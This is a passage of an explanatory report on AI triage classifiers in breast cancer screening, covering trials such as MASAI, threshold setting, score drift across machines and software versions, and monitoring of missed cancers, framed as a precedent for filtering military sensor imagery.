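# AI triage of medical images as a precedent for filtering military sensor data

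## How screening mammograms are read and where a classifier comes in

A triage classifier is a model that scores each item in a stream of images or signals to determine how much human review it gets, or how soon. Hospitals already use such models on X-rays and scans. Military and intelligence agencies have a similar problem on a larger scale. Their satellites, drones and other sensors deliver more data than analysts can view, and the agencies must decide whether a classifier may choose what the analysts see. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery, expects that its data volume may triple within five to ten years. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* reports that its computer-vision programme, Maven, already helps direct analysts to "abnormal or significant activity".

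In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) argues for going further and adopting AI faster. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, holds that no workforce can keep pace with the imagery unaided and calls medical radiology "the instructive parallel" because machines make the first pass while people remain responsible for the judgment. The paper supports this parallel with a newspaper article about hospitals, not the clinical trials. A "first pass" could also mean that analysts still review the images in which the machine finds nothing, that they review them later, or that they never review them.

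Breast cancer screening is a good place to study that difference, because researchers there have deliberately reduced human review and recorded the results. They did so in prospective studies, which apply a new procedure to exams as they come in rather than to archived ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without a classifier. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study that followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. Cancers that readers miss also tend to come to light, because they often cause symptoms within a year or two and a doctor then finds them. England's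 programme monitors these late discoveries every year, according to *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*.

### One mammogram, from two readers to a biopsy

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms, typically between 50 and 70 years old, every two or three years. In Germany, a radiographer takes two images of each breast, and two radiologists then read them independently. This practice, called double reading, is standard in European screening. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the Norwegian system, in which each reader gives each breast a score from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). The median reading there takes 25 seconds. But *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) describes unblinded double reading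 in the Swedish region of Skåne, where the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion.

If both readers see nothing suspicious, the woman gets a normal result and an invitation to the next screening round. If either German reader finds the images suspicious, or either Norwegian reader gives a score of 2 or more, the exam goes to a consensus meeting. In Germany, at least one head radiologist joins the two readers at this meeting. They either dismiss the finding or recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound, magnified X-ray views or magnetic resonance imaging. Some recalled women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for the laboratory.

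In the German study, where radiologists read some of the exams with a classifier's help, about 118 of every 1,000 exams went to consensus. About 42 women per 1,000 were called back for further tests, 10 had a biopsy, and 6 had cancer, so roughly 36 of the 42 recalls were false alarms. In Norway in 2024, 72 exams per 1,000 went to consensus, 32 women were recalled, and 6 had cancer. Programmes in most countries recall 20 to 45 women per 1,000 and find about 5 to 7 cancers, but England found 9 per 1,000 in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Part of the gap between England and Norway is probably because England screens every three years and Norway every two, which gives cancers in England longer to appear between rounds.

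*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures what a second reader added across 99,013 screens. The first radiologist's recalls found 616 cancers. The second radiologist recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. That raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. The second reader read about 1,200 exams for each extra cancer. A consensus meeting can reverse some of the extra recalls. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites research in which double reading produced more recalls than single reading when there was no consensus meeting, and fewer when there was one.

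Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and an hour of a radiologist's time for a recall, so one needless recall takes as much time as sixty readings. They estimate that replacing one Norwegian reader with a machine would save about 3.3 person-years of work annually, but that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6. A classifier that reduces the number of readings can therefore still increase the total work if it sends more women back for tests.

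### The basic measures

Screening 10,000 women once with ordinary double reading finds about 50 cancers, and about 18 more come to light afterwards. These figures are calculated from the rates that Gommers and colleagues report for the half of their trial without a classifier. The 50 are screen-detected cancers, diagnosed after the exam led to a recall. The 18 are interval cancers, diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one, or within two years of the last screen.

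Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, here 50 out of 68, or about 74%. Prevalence is the share of items in a set that contain what the readers are looking for, here 68 in 10,000, or about 0.7%. Counting all 68 as present at the screen is a slight simplification, since some interval cancers start to grow only afterward. Accuracy is a nearly worthless measure at such a low prevalence, because a model that labelled every exam normal would be right 99.3% of the time and find no cancers.

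*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites research in which reviewers who knew about the later diagnosis could see the cancer on the earlier mammogram in only 20–25% of cases. An interval cancer therefore does not prove that a reader made an error. The interval cancer rate is still the best check on what a programme misses, but it would not fall to zero even with perfect readers.

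A classifier gives each exam a score. In the German software, the score runs from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). A routing rule is a fixed rule that assigns each exam a path based on its score, such as reading by one person or two. A threshold is a score at which the path changes. The German developers set one threshold so that about 60% of exams fell below it and got a "normal" tag, and another so that about 1.5% scored above it and could trigger a warning.

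Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 exams fall below a threshold, and that 4 of the 68 cancers are among them. Those 4 exams are the classifier's false negatives, because they scored low but contain a cancer. Whether the programme also misses them depends on the routing rule, since a radiologist who still reads the low-scored exams may catch some of them. A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers among the low-scored exams but give radiologists more exams to read. With one cancer per 1,500 low-scored exams, a spot check of 300 would most likely find none, and whoever ran it might conclude that the classifier misses nothing.

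The same scarcity of cancers makes it hard to compare two procedures. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, calculate that 10,000 screens at a typical prevalence of 0.5% yield about 50 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.14 percentage points, or about 36 to 64 cancers. If a new procedure found 45 cancers instead of 50, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance, which is why the important studies are so large.

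Researchers deal with the remaining uncertainty by setting a non-inferiority margin before the trial starts. The margin is how much worse a new method may be and still count as acceptable. MASAI's margin was 20% on the interval cancer rate. With about 18 interval cancers per 10,000 women under ordinary reading, the limit was about 21, and the whole confidence interval had to stay below it, not just the measured rate. Eisemann and colleagues used a margin of 10% on the number of cancers detected. Study designers can't derive the margin from the data, so they have to decide how much harm they are prepared to risk in exchange for less work or some other benefit.

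MASAI compared two groups of women, whereas a paired design puts the same exams through both the old and the new procedure. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, used a paired design. If both procedures found the same 60 cancers, the old one alone found 3 more, and the new one alone found 7 more, the comparison would rest on the 10 cancers on which they differed. Chance differences between two groups of women would not affect it. The drawback is that a woman is treated even if only one procedure finds her cancer, so nobody learns whether it would have surfaced as an interval cancer under the other procedure alone.

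### Five ways a classifier can change the review

Sossavi and colleagues sort the published arrangements into three families: a machine as an independent second reader, triage, and marks on the image that radiologists see while they read. The five arrangements below all change the review itself, whereas marks alone do not change how many people look at an exam or when. The consequences of a mistake differ considerably among the five.

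| Routing rule | Cost of a score that is wrongly low | Cost of a score that is wrongly high | Can a person still correct a wrongly low score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader instead of two for low-scored exams | The exam loses its second chance of detection | A second reading, as in ordinary screening | Yes, the remaining reader |
| No reader for low-scored exams | The cancer stays hidden until symptoms or the next round | Readings that ordinary screening would need anyway | No, not in that round |
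| A machine in place of one reader on every exam | Detection rests on one person | An extra human reading or consensus discussion | Yes, the remaining reader |
| An alert after the human has decided | No alert appears, and the human decision stands | An extra look, perhaps a needless recall | Only in the ordinary reading, which the exam has in full |
| A changed reading order | The exam waits longer | Other exams wait behind it | Yes, once a reader reaches it |

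MASAI used the first rule. The case for it is that the extra cancers a second reader finds, one per 1,200 exams on average, should be much rarer among exams with a low score. Official guidelines differ. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest double reading with AI support and advise against replacing it with AI-supported single reading, though they rate the evidence for both suggestions as very low certainty. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that new Italian guidelines suggest using AI to select which exams get one reader and which get two, but advise against replacing the second reader with a machine.

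Going from one reader to none is a bigger step than it might seem, because no radiologist is left to overrule the classifier. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, treat a classifier's output as an optional aid that the radiologist may always overrule. In the Spanish trial, low-scored exams count as normal without being read, and two radiologists read the rest. Some designs in the review by Sossavi and colleagues also recall women automatically if their exams score at the top of the range, so people read only the exams in the middle.

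When a machine replaces one reader, much depends on how its disagreements with the remaining reader are resolved. One design recalls the woman if either finds the exam suspicious. Others bring in a second radiologist, as in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) modelled a more cautious variant, in which the machine's result counts only when neither it nor the first reader finds a reason for a recall. The classifier can then remove the need for a second reading but can never cause a recall by itself. This treats a low-scored exam much as the first rule does, since one person reads it in both cases.

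The late alert doesn't replace any human reading. In the German software, it appears right after a radiologist calls a highly scored exam unsuspicious, showing the suspicious region and prompting a second look. De Vries and colleagues placed it later, after both readers and any arbitration had finished without a recall. In both designs, people make their first judgment before seeing the alert. The alert adds work, so on its own it doesn't help an organisation that is short of readers.

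Changing the order of the worklist, the queue of exams waiting for a reader, seems the mildest of the five as long as somebody eventually reads the whole queue. A small example is the German software's tab that shows only the exams tagged "normal", one after another, for quick reading. A wrong score delays the reading of an exam, which matters more for an emergency scan than for a routine mammogram. Screening programmes do read the whole queue, because every woman is owed a result. Where images arrive faster than people can view them, nobody reads the ones at the bottom, and a rule meant to change only the order has the same effect as the rule with no reader.

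## Setting the score threshold and keeping it calibrated

Every routing rule needs a score threshold. Programmes usually choose one by running the classifier over archived exams with known outcomes and counting how many exams, and how many cancers, fall below each possible threshold. They then pick a threshold with an acceptable balance between work saved and cancers missed. Ideally they check that choice on a second set of exams, because a threshold tends to look better on the exams used to choose it.

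### What changes as the threshold moves

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports this count for 1,017,208 exams performed between 2004 and 2021 at ten centres of the national programme, BreastScreen Norway. Like the German software, the software it evaluated gives each exam one score for ruling cancer out and another for flagging it. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers in these exams, and another 1,812 appeared later as interval cancers. The first three columns after the threshold come from the study. The last column, calculated from its figures, gives the rate of screen-detected cancers among only the exams that each step in the threshold adds to the low-scored group.

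| Share of exams below the threshold | Screen-detected cancers below it | Interval cancers below it | Share of all 7,789 cancers | Screen-detected cancers per 10,000 added exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 4.7% | 0.4 |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 9.4% | 4 |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 13.3% | 9 |
| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 19.8% | 22 |

At the 70% threshold, about 712,000 exams score low and contain 732 cancers, or roughly 1.0 per 1,000. The other 305,000 exams contain 7,057 cancers, or about 23 per 1,000. The classifier separates the two groups well, but the low-scored group contains cancers at all four thresholds.

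The last column matters most to whoever sets the threshold. Radiologists had found one cancer per 24,000 exams in the lowest-scored half of the archive, but one per 460 between the 80% and 90% thresholds. An average over the whole low-scored group hides this difference because the very safe exams at the bottom dilute the riskier ones near the threshold. At the 90% threshold, that average is one screen-detected cancer per 2,200 exams, about a fifth of the rate between 80% and 90%.

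The same trade-off appears in the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, by Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), which covers seven retrospective studies with 447,676 exams. Five of the studies tested versions of Transpara, a commercial classifier that scores exams from 1 to 10. Per 10,000 exams, a threshold at 3 would flag about 7,200 exams without cancer and miss 2 cancers, while a threshold at 9 would flag about 1,100 and miss 12. Raising the threshold from 3 to 9 therefore avoids about 600 false flags for each additional missed cancer. The review reports the 12 misses as 0.12% of all exams, but at a typical prevalence of 0.7% they would be about a sixth of the cancers.

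Some researchers choose the threshold by formula. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) used the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Specificity is the share of exams without cancer that the classifier leaves unflagged. Their 22,673 Swiss exams included 130 cancers, so one percentage point of sensitivity represented 1.3 cancers and one point of specificity represented about 225 exams without cancer. The index weights these points equally, so it implicitly treats detecting one more cancer as equivalent to avoiding about 170 needless flags.

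Whether 170 flags are too many depends on what each flag triggers. If it triggers a one-minute second reading, they take about three hours of a radiologist's time. If it triggers an hour-long recall, they take 170 hours, and 170 women are called back for nothing. A threshold set for one routing rule therefore can't be reused for another. Transpara's top score would be an unremarkable trigger for a second reading, but *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* warns that recalling every woman whose exam gets that score would produce a recall rate of about 10%, two to four times the normal Norwegian rate.

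The prospective study by de Vries and colleagues also compared triage rules that differed in threshold and in some small details. One modelled rule would have saved 44% of the reading work and missed one cancer that ordinary double reading found. The more cautious rule, in which the machine cannot cause a recall, would have saved 37% and missed none. A difference of one cancer could easily be chance, so the study is better evidence about the work saved than about the safety of either threshold.

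### Which cancers count as missed

The miss rate at the Norwegian 70% threshold depends on the reference standard, the record of true outcomes that researchers use to judge whether a classifier was right. Of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found, 107 (1.8%) scored low. Including cancers diagnosed later raises the figure to 732 of 7,789 (9.4%).

A reference standard that includes only what radiologists found is partly circular. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer, the exam is archived as healthy, and a classifier that also overlooks it is scored as correct. A Spanish study in the review by Zeng and colleagues is an extreme case. It included 98 screen-detected and 15 interval cancers, and at a threshold of 7 the classifier missed 13 cancers, all of them interval cancers. It therefore missed 11.5% of all known cancers but none of those the radiologists had found.

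A classifier's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on which cancers are counted. Google's study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested the company's classifier on 115,973 past exams from five screening services in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Its sensitivity was 91.3% when only screen-detected cancers counted, but 54.1% when every cancer diagnosed within 39 months counted, including those found at the next screening round. By the 39-month measure, the first radiologist to read each exam had a sensitivity of 43.7%.

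The longer standard is harsh, since 789 of its 2,001 cancers were found only at the next round, normally three years later, and some of them probably didn't exist at the first screen. So neither figure is the classifier's true sensitivity. The comparison with the radiologist is more informative, because the same standard applies to both. But a correct flag on an exam doesn't always mean that the classifier saw the cancer. It flagged 25% of the exams that preceded an interval cancer, and it marked the precise lesion in 58% of those flagged exams.

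Follow-up records also have gaps. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases can lack interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service's interval cancer rate matched its nationally reported rate. Without that correction, both the classifier and the radiologists would have looked better than they were.

The Norwegian 9.4%, though, overstates the harm that a filter would do. Two radiologists had already read the 625 low-scored exams that were followed by interval cancers, and screening had not found those cancers, so leaving the exams unread would not have added to the misses. The added harm would come from the 107 cancers that the radiologists did find in low-scored exams. Hovda and colleagues calculate that sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to a little over 75% if nobody had read the low-scored exams. That is one additional missed cancer per 9,500 women screened,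 with about 1.4 million fewer readings in total.

The 625 interval cancers that the Norwegian software scored low are better described as lost opportunities, and many probably could not have been caught at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists re-read 119 Swiss exams that preceded an interval cancer, mixed with normal exams and without being told where the cancer later appeared. They found something that warranted further tests in 37 of the 119. The study's classifier scored 64 of the 119 below 25 out of 100, and only 10 of those 64 were among the 37. If the Norwegian software behaved similarly, about 100 of its 625 low-scored cancers would have been visible to a careful reader. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different products in different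 countries, but it suggests that a realistic count of misses lies between the two official ones.

Of the invasive Norwegian interval cancers with low scores and a known subtype, 19% were triple-negative, an aggressive type, compared with 7% among interval cancers in the top 3% of scores. Such fast-growing tumours are more likely to have been too small to see at screening.

Both radiologists had given 12 of the 107 low-scored cancers a suspicion score of at least 3 out of 5, and Hovda and colleagues think the classifier should most likely have scored them higher. These 12 are more worrying because they show that the classifier's errors were not confined to borderline images that people also find hard. In another 40 of the 107, one radiologist had seen nothing and the other had given a score of only 2. A rule that keeps one radiologist would probably catch most of the 12, but how many of the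 40 it caught would depend largely on which radiologist remained.

### What archived exams cannot show

Retrospective results can look encouraging, as in a French study from 2026. Murphy's *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reports that a classifier scored 76.6% of the study's 55,589 mammograms as low-risk. In France, a second radiologist reads only the exams that the first one considers negative, and the researchers wanted to know which of those exams could skip the second reading. All the exams in the study had a normal or benign first reading, according to its registry entry on MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials.

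Murphy reports 183 additional recalls, 12 of which led to a cancer diagnosis, and one of those 12 cancers was in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes the recalls to the classifier, but given the registry entry, they more likely came from the second radiologists. If so, dropping about 42,600 second readings would have meant missing one cancer. The reduction in readings is well established, but the share of second-reader cancers that score low is uncertain. With 1 out of 12, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 38%.

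The French researchers call for prospective studies, and more archived exams would not remove the need for them. The radiologists in an archive read their exams without a triage classifier, so they did not know which exams would score low, and their worklists still included the easy ones. In live use, a reader who knows that an exam scored low may look at it less carefully. Removing exams also raises the prevalence of cancer in the rest. In the Norwegian archive, removing the lowest-scored 70% would raise it from about 8 to 23 cancers per 1,000 exams, and readers might recall more women, or fewer, as a result.

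Simulations have to leave out how people and software interact. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a German analysis of archived exams, assumes that radiologists accept every label the classifier is confident about, to avoid guessing at that interaction. The Norwegian estimate of just over 75% sensitivity likewise treats the original readings of the higher-scored exams as fixed.

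The possible gains are just as uncertain as the losses. Among the 1% of Norwegian exams with the highest scores on the software's flagging scale, 147 preceded an interval cancer, but the classifier would not necessarily have found all of those cancers early. One or both radiologists had already sent 51 of the exams to a consensus meeting. The meeting dismissed 30, and the other 21 women came back for tests that found no cancer. A high score might or might not have changed those decisions.

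### When the same score stops meaning the same thing

A threshold chosen on old exams is reliable only if new exams resemble them. Changes in the machines, the patients or the software can make new exams different, which is called drift.

Kelly and colleagues encountered drift almost immediately. They used data from around 2016 to set a threshold for each of two London screening services, then ran the classifier on live exams at 12 sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It ran in shadow mode, meaning that the researchers recorded its decisions but no radiologist acted on them. They wanted the classifier's recall rate to exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points.

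| | Classifier's recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers reviewed the figures after about two weeks and adjusted both thresholds. That brought the first service to its target, while the second remained more than five points above the first reader. The scores had moved upward as a whole, so the old threshold was in the wrong place. The classifier could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exam with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, was 0.98 on both old and new exams. A new threshold can correct this kind of drift, but not a classifier that has started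 to rank cancers below healthy exams.

Newer equipment was one likely cause. In the archived exams, the classifier would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older model. The radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women than in 2016. This complicates recalibration, because the human recall rate used as the benchmark also drifts.

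Upward drift in a triage classifier's scores mostly adds work, but downward drift is dangerous because more cancers fall below the threshold. Blum and colleagues found an example in a Swiss programme that used machines from three manufacturers. The median score was 10 out of 100 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines, although the women were similar. With a shared threshold of 23, the classifier flagged 23.5% of the Siemens exams and 5.0% of the Philips exams. It missed 2 of 62 screen-detected cancers on Siemens and 12 of 33 on Philips.

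Across the whole programme, the classifier would have detected 4.8 cancers per 1,000 exams against 5.1 under double reading, a difference within the range of chance and so unlikely to have caused concern. Separate thresholds for each machine reduced the number of flagged exams by almost a third, but the classifier still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers. There were too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one set of exams and test them on another, so even this result probably slightly overstates the classifier's performance. The manufacturer had licensed the classifier for all three machines, but the researchers suspect that the developer trained it on too few Philips images. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using a classifier on some machines.

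Even images from the same machine can change after a software update. Blum and colleagues warn of this for mammography equipment, and it happened at a screening centre in Scotland, where the share of exams that a classifier would have recalled each month roughly tripled, from 8–13% to 24–39%. The classifier itself had not changed, and radiologists read the new images just as well as the old ones, so a person looking at the screen may not notice anything wrong. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that smaller differences in how staff take the images also affect both AI and radiologists.

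The last source of change is an update to the classifier. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, scored 117,709 Norwegian exams with two versions of Transpara. The share of exams with a score from 1 to 7 barely changed, from 68.1% with the old version to 68.4% with the new one, but the number of screen-detected cancers among them fell from 32 to 10, and the number of interval cancers rose from 61 to 67.

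The new version was better on balance, but not for every exam. Eleven screen-detected cancers lost the top score the old version had given them, and both radiologists had found three of these at least moderately suspicious. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it. A programme that installs the new version probably gets a better classifier, but the Swedish MASAI trial measured interval cancers with the old one.

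### What to monitor, and what monitoring misses

A programme can watch several signals after it has set a threshold. The quickest ones say the least about missed cancers.

| Signal | Usable after | Problem it can reveal | Problem it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exams below the threshold | Days | All scores moving up or down | A change in which cancers score low |
| Score distribution for each machine, site and software version | Days to weeks | One machine with unusual scores | Poorer ranking of cancers within the same distribution |
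| Recall rate by score | Weeks | Readers who treat high or low scores differently than before | Cancers that the readers overlook |
| Screen-detected cancers by score | Months to years | More cancers among the low-scored exams | Cancers that the readers overlook |
| Interval cancers by score | Two years or more | Cancers that readers and classifier both overlooked | Whether the cancer was visible at the screen |

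The first signal, the share of low-scored exams, stayed stable when Transpara was updated, so a programme that watched only that share would have missed the change. The new version was better, but the share could have been just as stable if the version had been worse. The Swiss example shows why the second signal needs to be broken down by machine.

Drift shows up sooner in the share of exams that score low than in the number of cancers detected among them. In a programme with 100,000 exams a year and the Norwegian 70% threshold, about 5,800 of each month's 8,300 exams would score low. Chance would move that share by only about half a percentage point, so a drop from 70% to 67% would stand out within a month. Those low-scored exams would contain about one screen-detected cancer a month. If drift doubled that to two, nobody could tell the increase from chance, and even a full year's count,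 21 instead of 10 or 11, would only just be convincing.

Kelly and colleagues ran into this problem in their live study, which included only 73 cancers. They used the recall rate as a substitute because outcomes were not yet available, and the figures still swung widely from week to week. They estimate that a programme needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers from a subgroup of women to measure sensitivity in that subgroup to within five percentage points. At the live study's cancer rate, that means about 19,000 to 25,000 exams. A single machine may take years to produce that many, and by then its software may have been updated again.

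Monitoring also depends on the routing rule. If no radiologist reads the low-scored exams, none of them can lead to a recall or a screen-detected cancer, so interval cancers are the only warning, and they come two years late. A programme could send a random sample of low-scored exams to ordinary double reading, but at the Norwegian rate it would have to read about 6,700 of them to find one cancer. For an agency that filters sensor data, sampling the discarded items might be the only check, since no later diagnosis reveals what the filter missed.

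If a programme uses a fixed score as its threshold, the share of low-scored exams will shift when the images change, and somebody can notice. If it keeps resetting the score so that exactly 70% of exams fall below it, the workload stays predictable but this signal disappears, because the share is always 70%. When a programme deliberately moves its threshold during live use, as one in Denmark did, the cancer rates of low-scored exams before and after the change are no longer comparable, because they come from different groups of exams.

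Some exams never get a score. The Norwegian software could only process exams with exactly four images. The live study in London left out about 15% of cases, for reasons such as breast implants, missing views and faulty image files. Zeng and colleagues found that only one of their seven studies reported on technical failures. A routing rule therefore needs an explicit path for exams without a score. In Google's design, these exams still go to two human readers, which is the safe default. A system that treated a missing score as a low one would remove review from exams that no classifier had examined.

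Recalibration is much easier after a classifier update than after a change of mammography machine. Before installing an update, a programme can run the new version over its archive and see which known cancers fall below the threshold, much as Larsen and colleagues did. A new machine has no archive of images. The programme can adjust the threshold until the new machine's recall rate or share of low-scored exams matches the old one's, but this assumes that both machines serve similar women and that the classifier ranks the new images equally well. The second assumption would probably have failed for the Philips machines in Switzerland. Alternatively, the programme can keep ordinary double reading for the new machine and record the classifier's scores without using them, until enough cancers have accumulated to check the ranking directly.

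## Giving low-scored exams one reader instead of two

The MASAI trial tested on live exams how radiologists read when a classifier decides which exams get a second reader, which researchers cannot learn from archived exams. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for a mammogram at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to either ordinary double reading or reading with a classifier.

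### How the trial assigned readers

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, used the classifier Transpara (version 1.7.0) to score each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each exam that scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam that scored 10, so about 92% of exams had one reader instead of two.

The classifier also supported the radiologists while they read. They could see every exam's score, both in the worklist and next to the images, because the researchers wanted the scores to influence them. For exams that scored 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists switched on after first reading the images without them. The software gave the top 1% of exams a special label, and the radiologists had instructions to recall women with this label unless the finding was an obvious false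 alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they were willing to overrule the classifier.

The software failed to process 342 exams in the classifier group, so two readers read them as usual. The researchers still counted these exams in the classifier group, because they kept every woman in her original group however her exam was read. The results therefore test the whole procedure, including its failures.

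The computer assigned each exam to a group only after a radiographer had taken the images, and neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group it was. The radiologists could tell, because they saw whether an exam had a score. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's exams to read. Without the die, the more skilled or enthusiastic readers might have gathered in one group. The only exception was that the one radiologist with two years' experience or less could not read exams alone.

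Interval cancers take two years to appear, so the researchers needed an earlier warning in case the rule was dangerous. They planned a check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. They also watched the overall recall rate, which had been 2.1% before the trial. A drop would have shown up within weeks and suggested that radiologists were overlooking cancers.

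### Fewer readings and more cancers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the readings, recalls and detected cancers for the whole trial. The interval cancer counts are from Gommers and colleagues, as reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

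| | With the classifier | Ordinary double reading | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

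The reduction in readings follows almost entirely from the rule, since removing one of two readings from 92% of exams cuts the total by about 46%. Consensus meetings account for most of the small difference from the published 44.2%. The number of these meetings barely changed, although the researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer more exams out of anxiety.

The trial did not measure the time saved. At the Norwegian allowances of one minute per reading and one hour per recall, the 48,444 fewer readings would save about 810 hours of radiologists' time, and the 83 additional recalls would take 83 hours. The net saving would be about 725 hours. The additional recalls reflect 76 more detected cancers and only 7 more false alarms in the classifier group.

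Lång and colleagues break down the detected cancers by score for the first 80,000 women, about half of whom were in the classifier group.

| Score | Exams | Readers | Marks on the images | Cancers detected | Exams per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 14 |

The classifier concentrated the cancers well. The 490 exams with the special label were only 1.2% of the group's exams but contained 136 of its 244 detected cancers.

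The rule is more questionable for exams that scored 8 or 9. Radiologists found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 of these exams, close to the 5.1 per 1,000 in the whole control group. In MASAI, a single radiologist therefore read exams that were about as likely to contain a detectable cancer as an average mammogram. A threshold between 7 and 8 would have kept the second reader for these exams and reduced readings by about 37% instead of 44%.

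Transpara was calibrated to give each score to about a tenth of exams, but in MASAI 77% scored 1 to 7 and only 7% scored 10. The rule therefore sent fewer exams to two readers than the calibration implied. The cancer detection rate did not fall, but the difference is another reason to measure the distribution of scores locally before fixing a threshold.

### Did more cancers go undetected?

The interval cancer rate was the trial's primary outcome and determined its sample size. Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% non-inferiority margin after weighing the number of interval cancers against the reading workload.

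There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the classifier and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That is between one fewer per 1,600 women screened and one more per about 3,000. The trial succeeded because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20.

The trial succeeded narrowly. If the classifier group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the standard formula for such ratios would put the upper bound at about 1.21, and the trial would have failed. The best estimate still favours the classifier, so the narrow margin is not evidence of harm. The margin was narrow because there were few interval cancers to compare, even among 106,000 women.

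Much of the coverage treated the result as a proven reduction. ecancer reports that the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports "significant decreases". The 12% is the observed difference between 1.55 and 1.76, but its p-value is 0.41. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about four out of ten such trials. Confirming a true reduction of 12% would take a trial with more than a million women.

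The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The classifier group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 2 centimetres or otherwise locally advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. Even the largest relative difference, in the aggressive subtypes, could be chance, since the confidence interval of the ratio would run from about 0.49 to 1.08. Still, if the rule saved work by letting dangerous cancers through, these counts would more likely have been higher in the classifier group.

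### Why sensitivity rose more than interval cancers fell

Sensitivity, unlike the interval cancer rate, improved by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.031). Screening found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with the classifier and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The two totals, 420 and 355, differ by 65. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The classifier group had 76 more screen-detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by far more.

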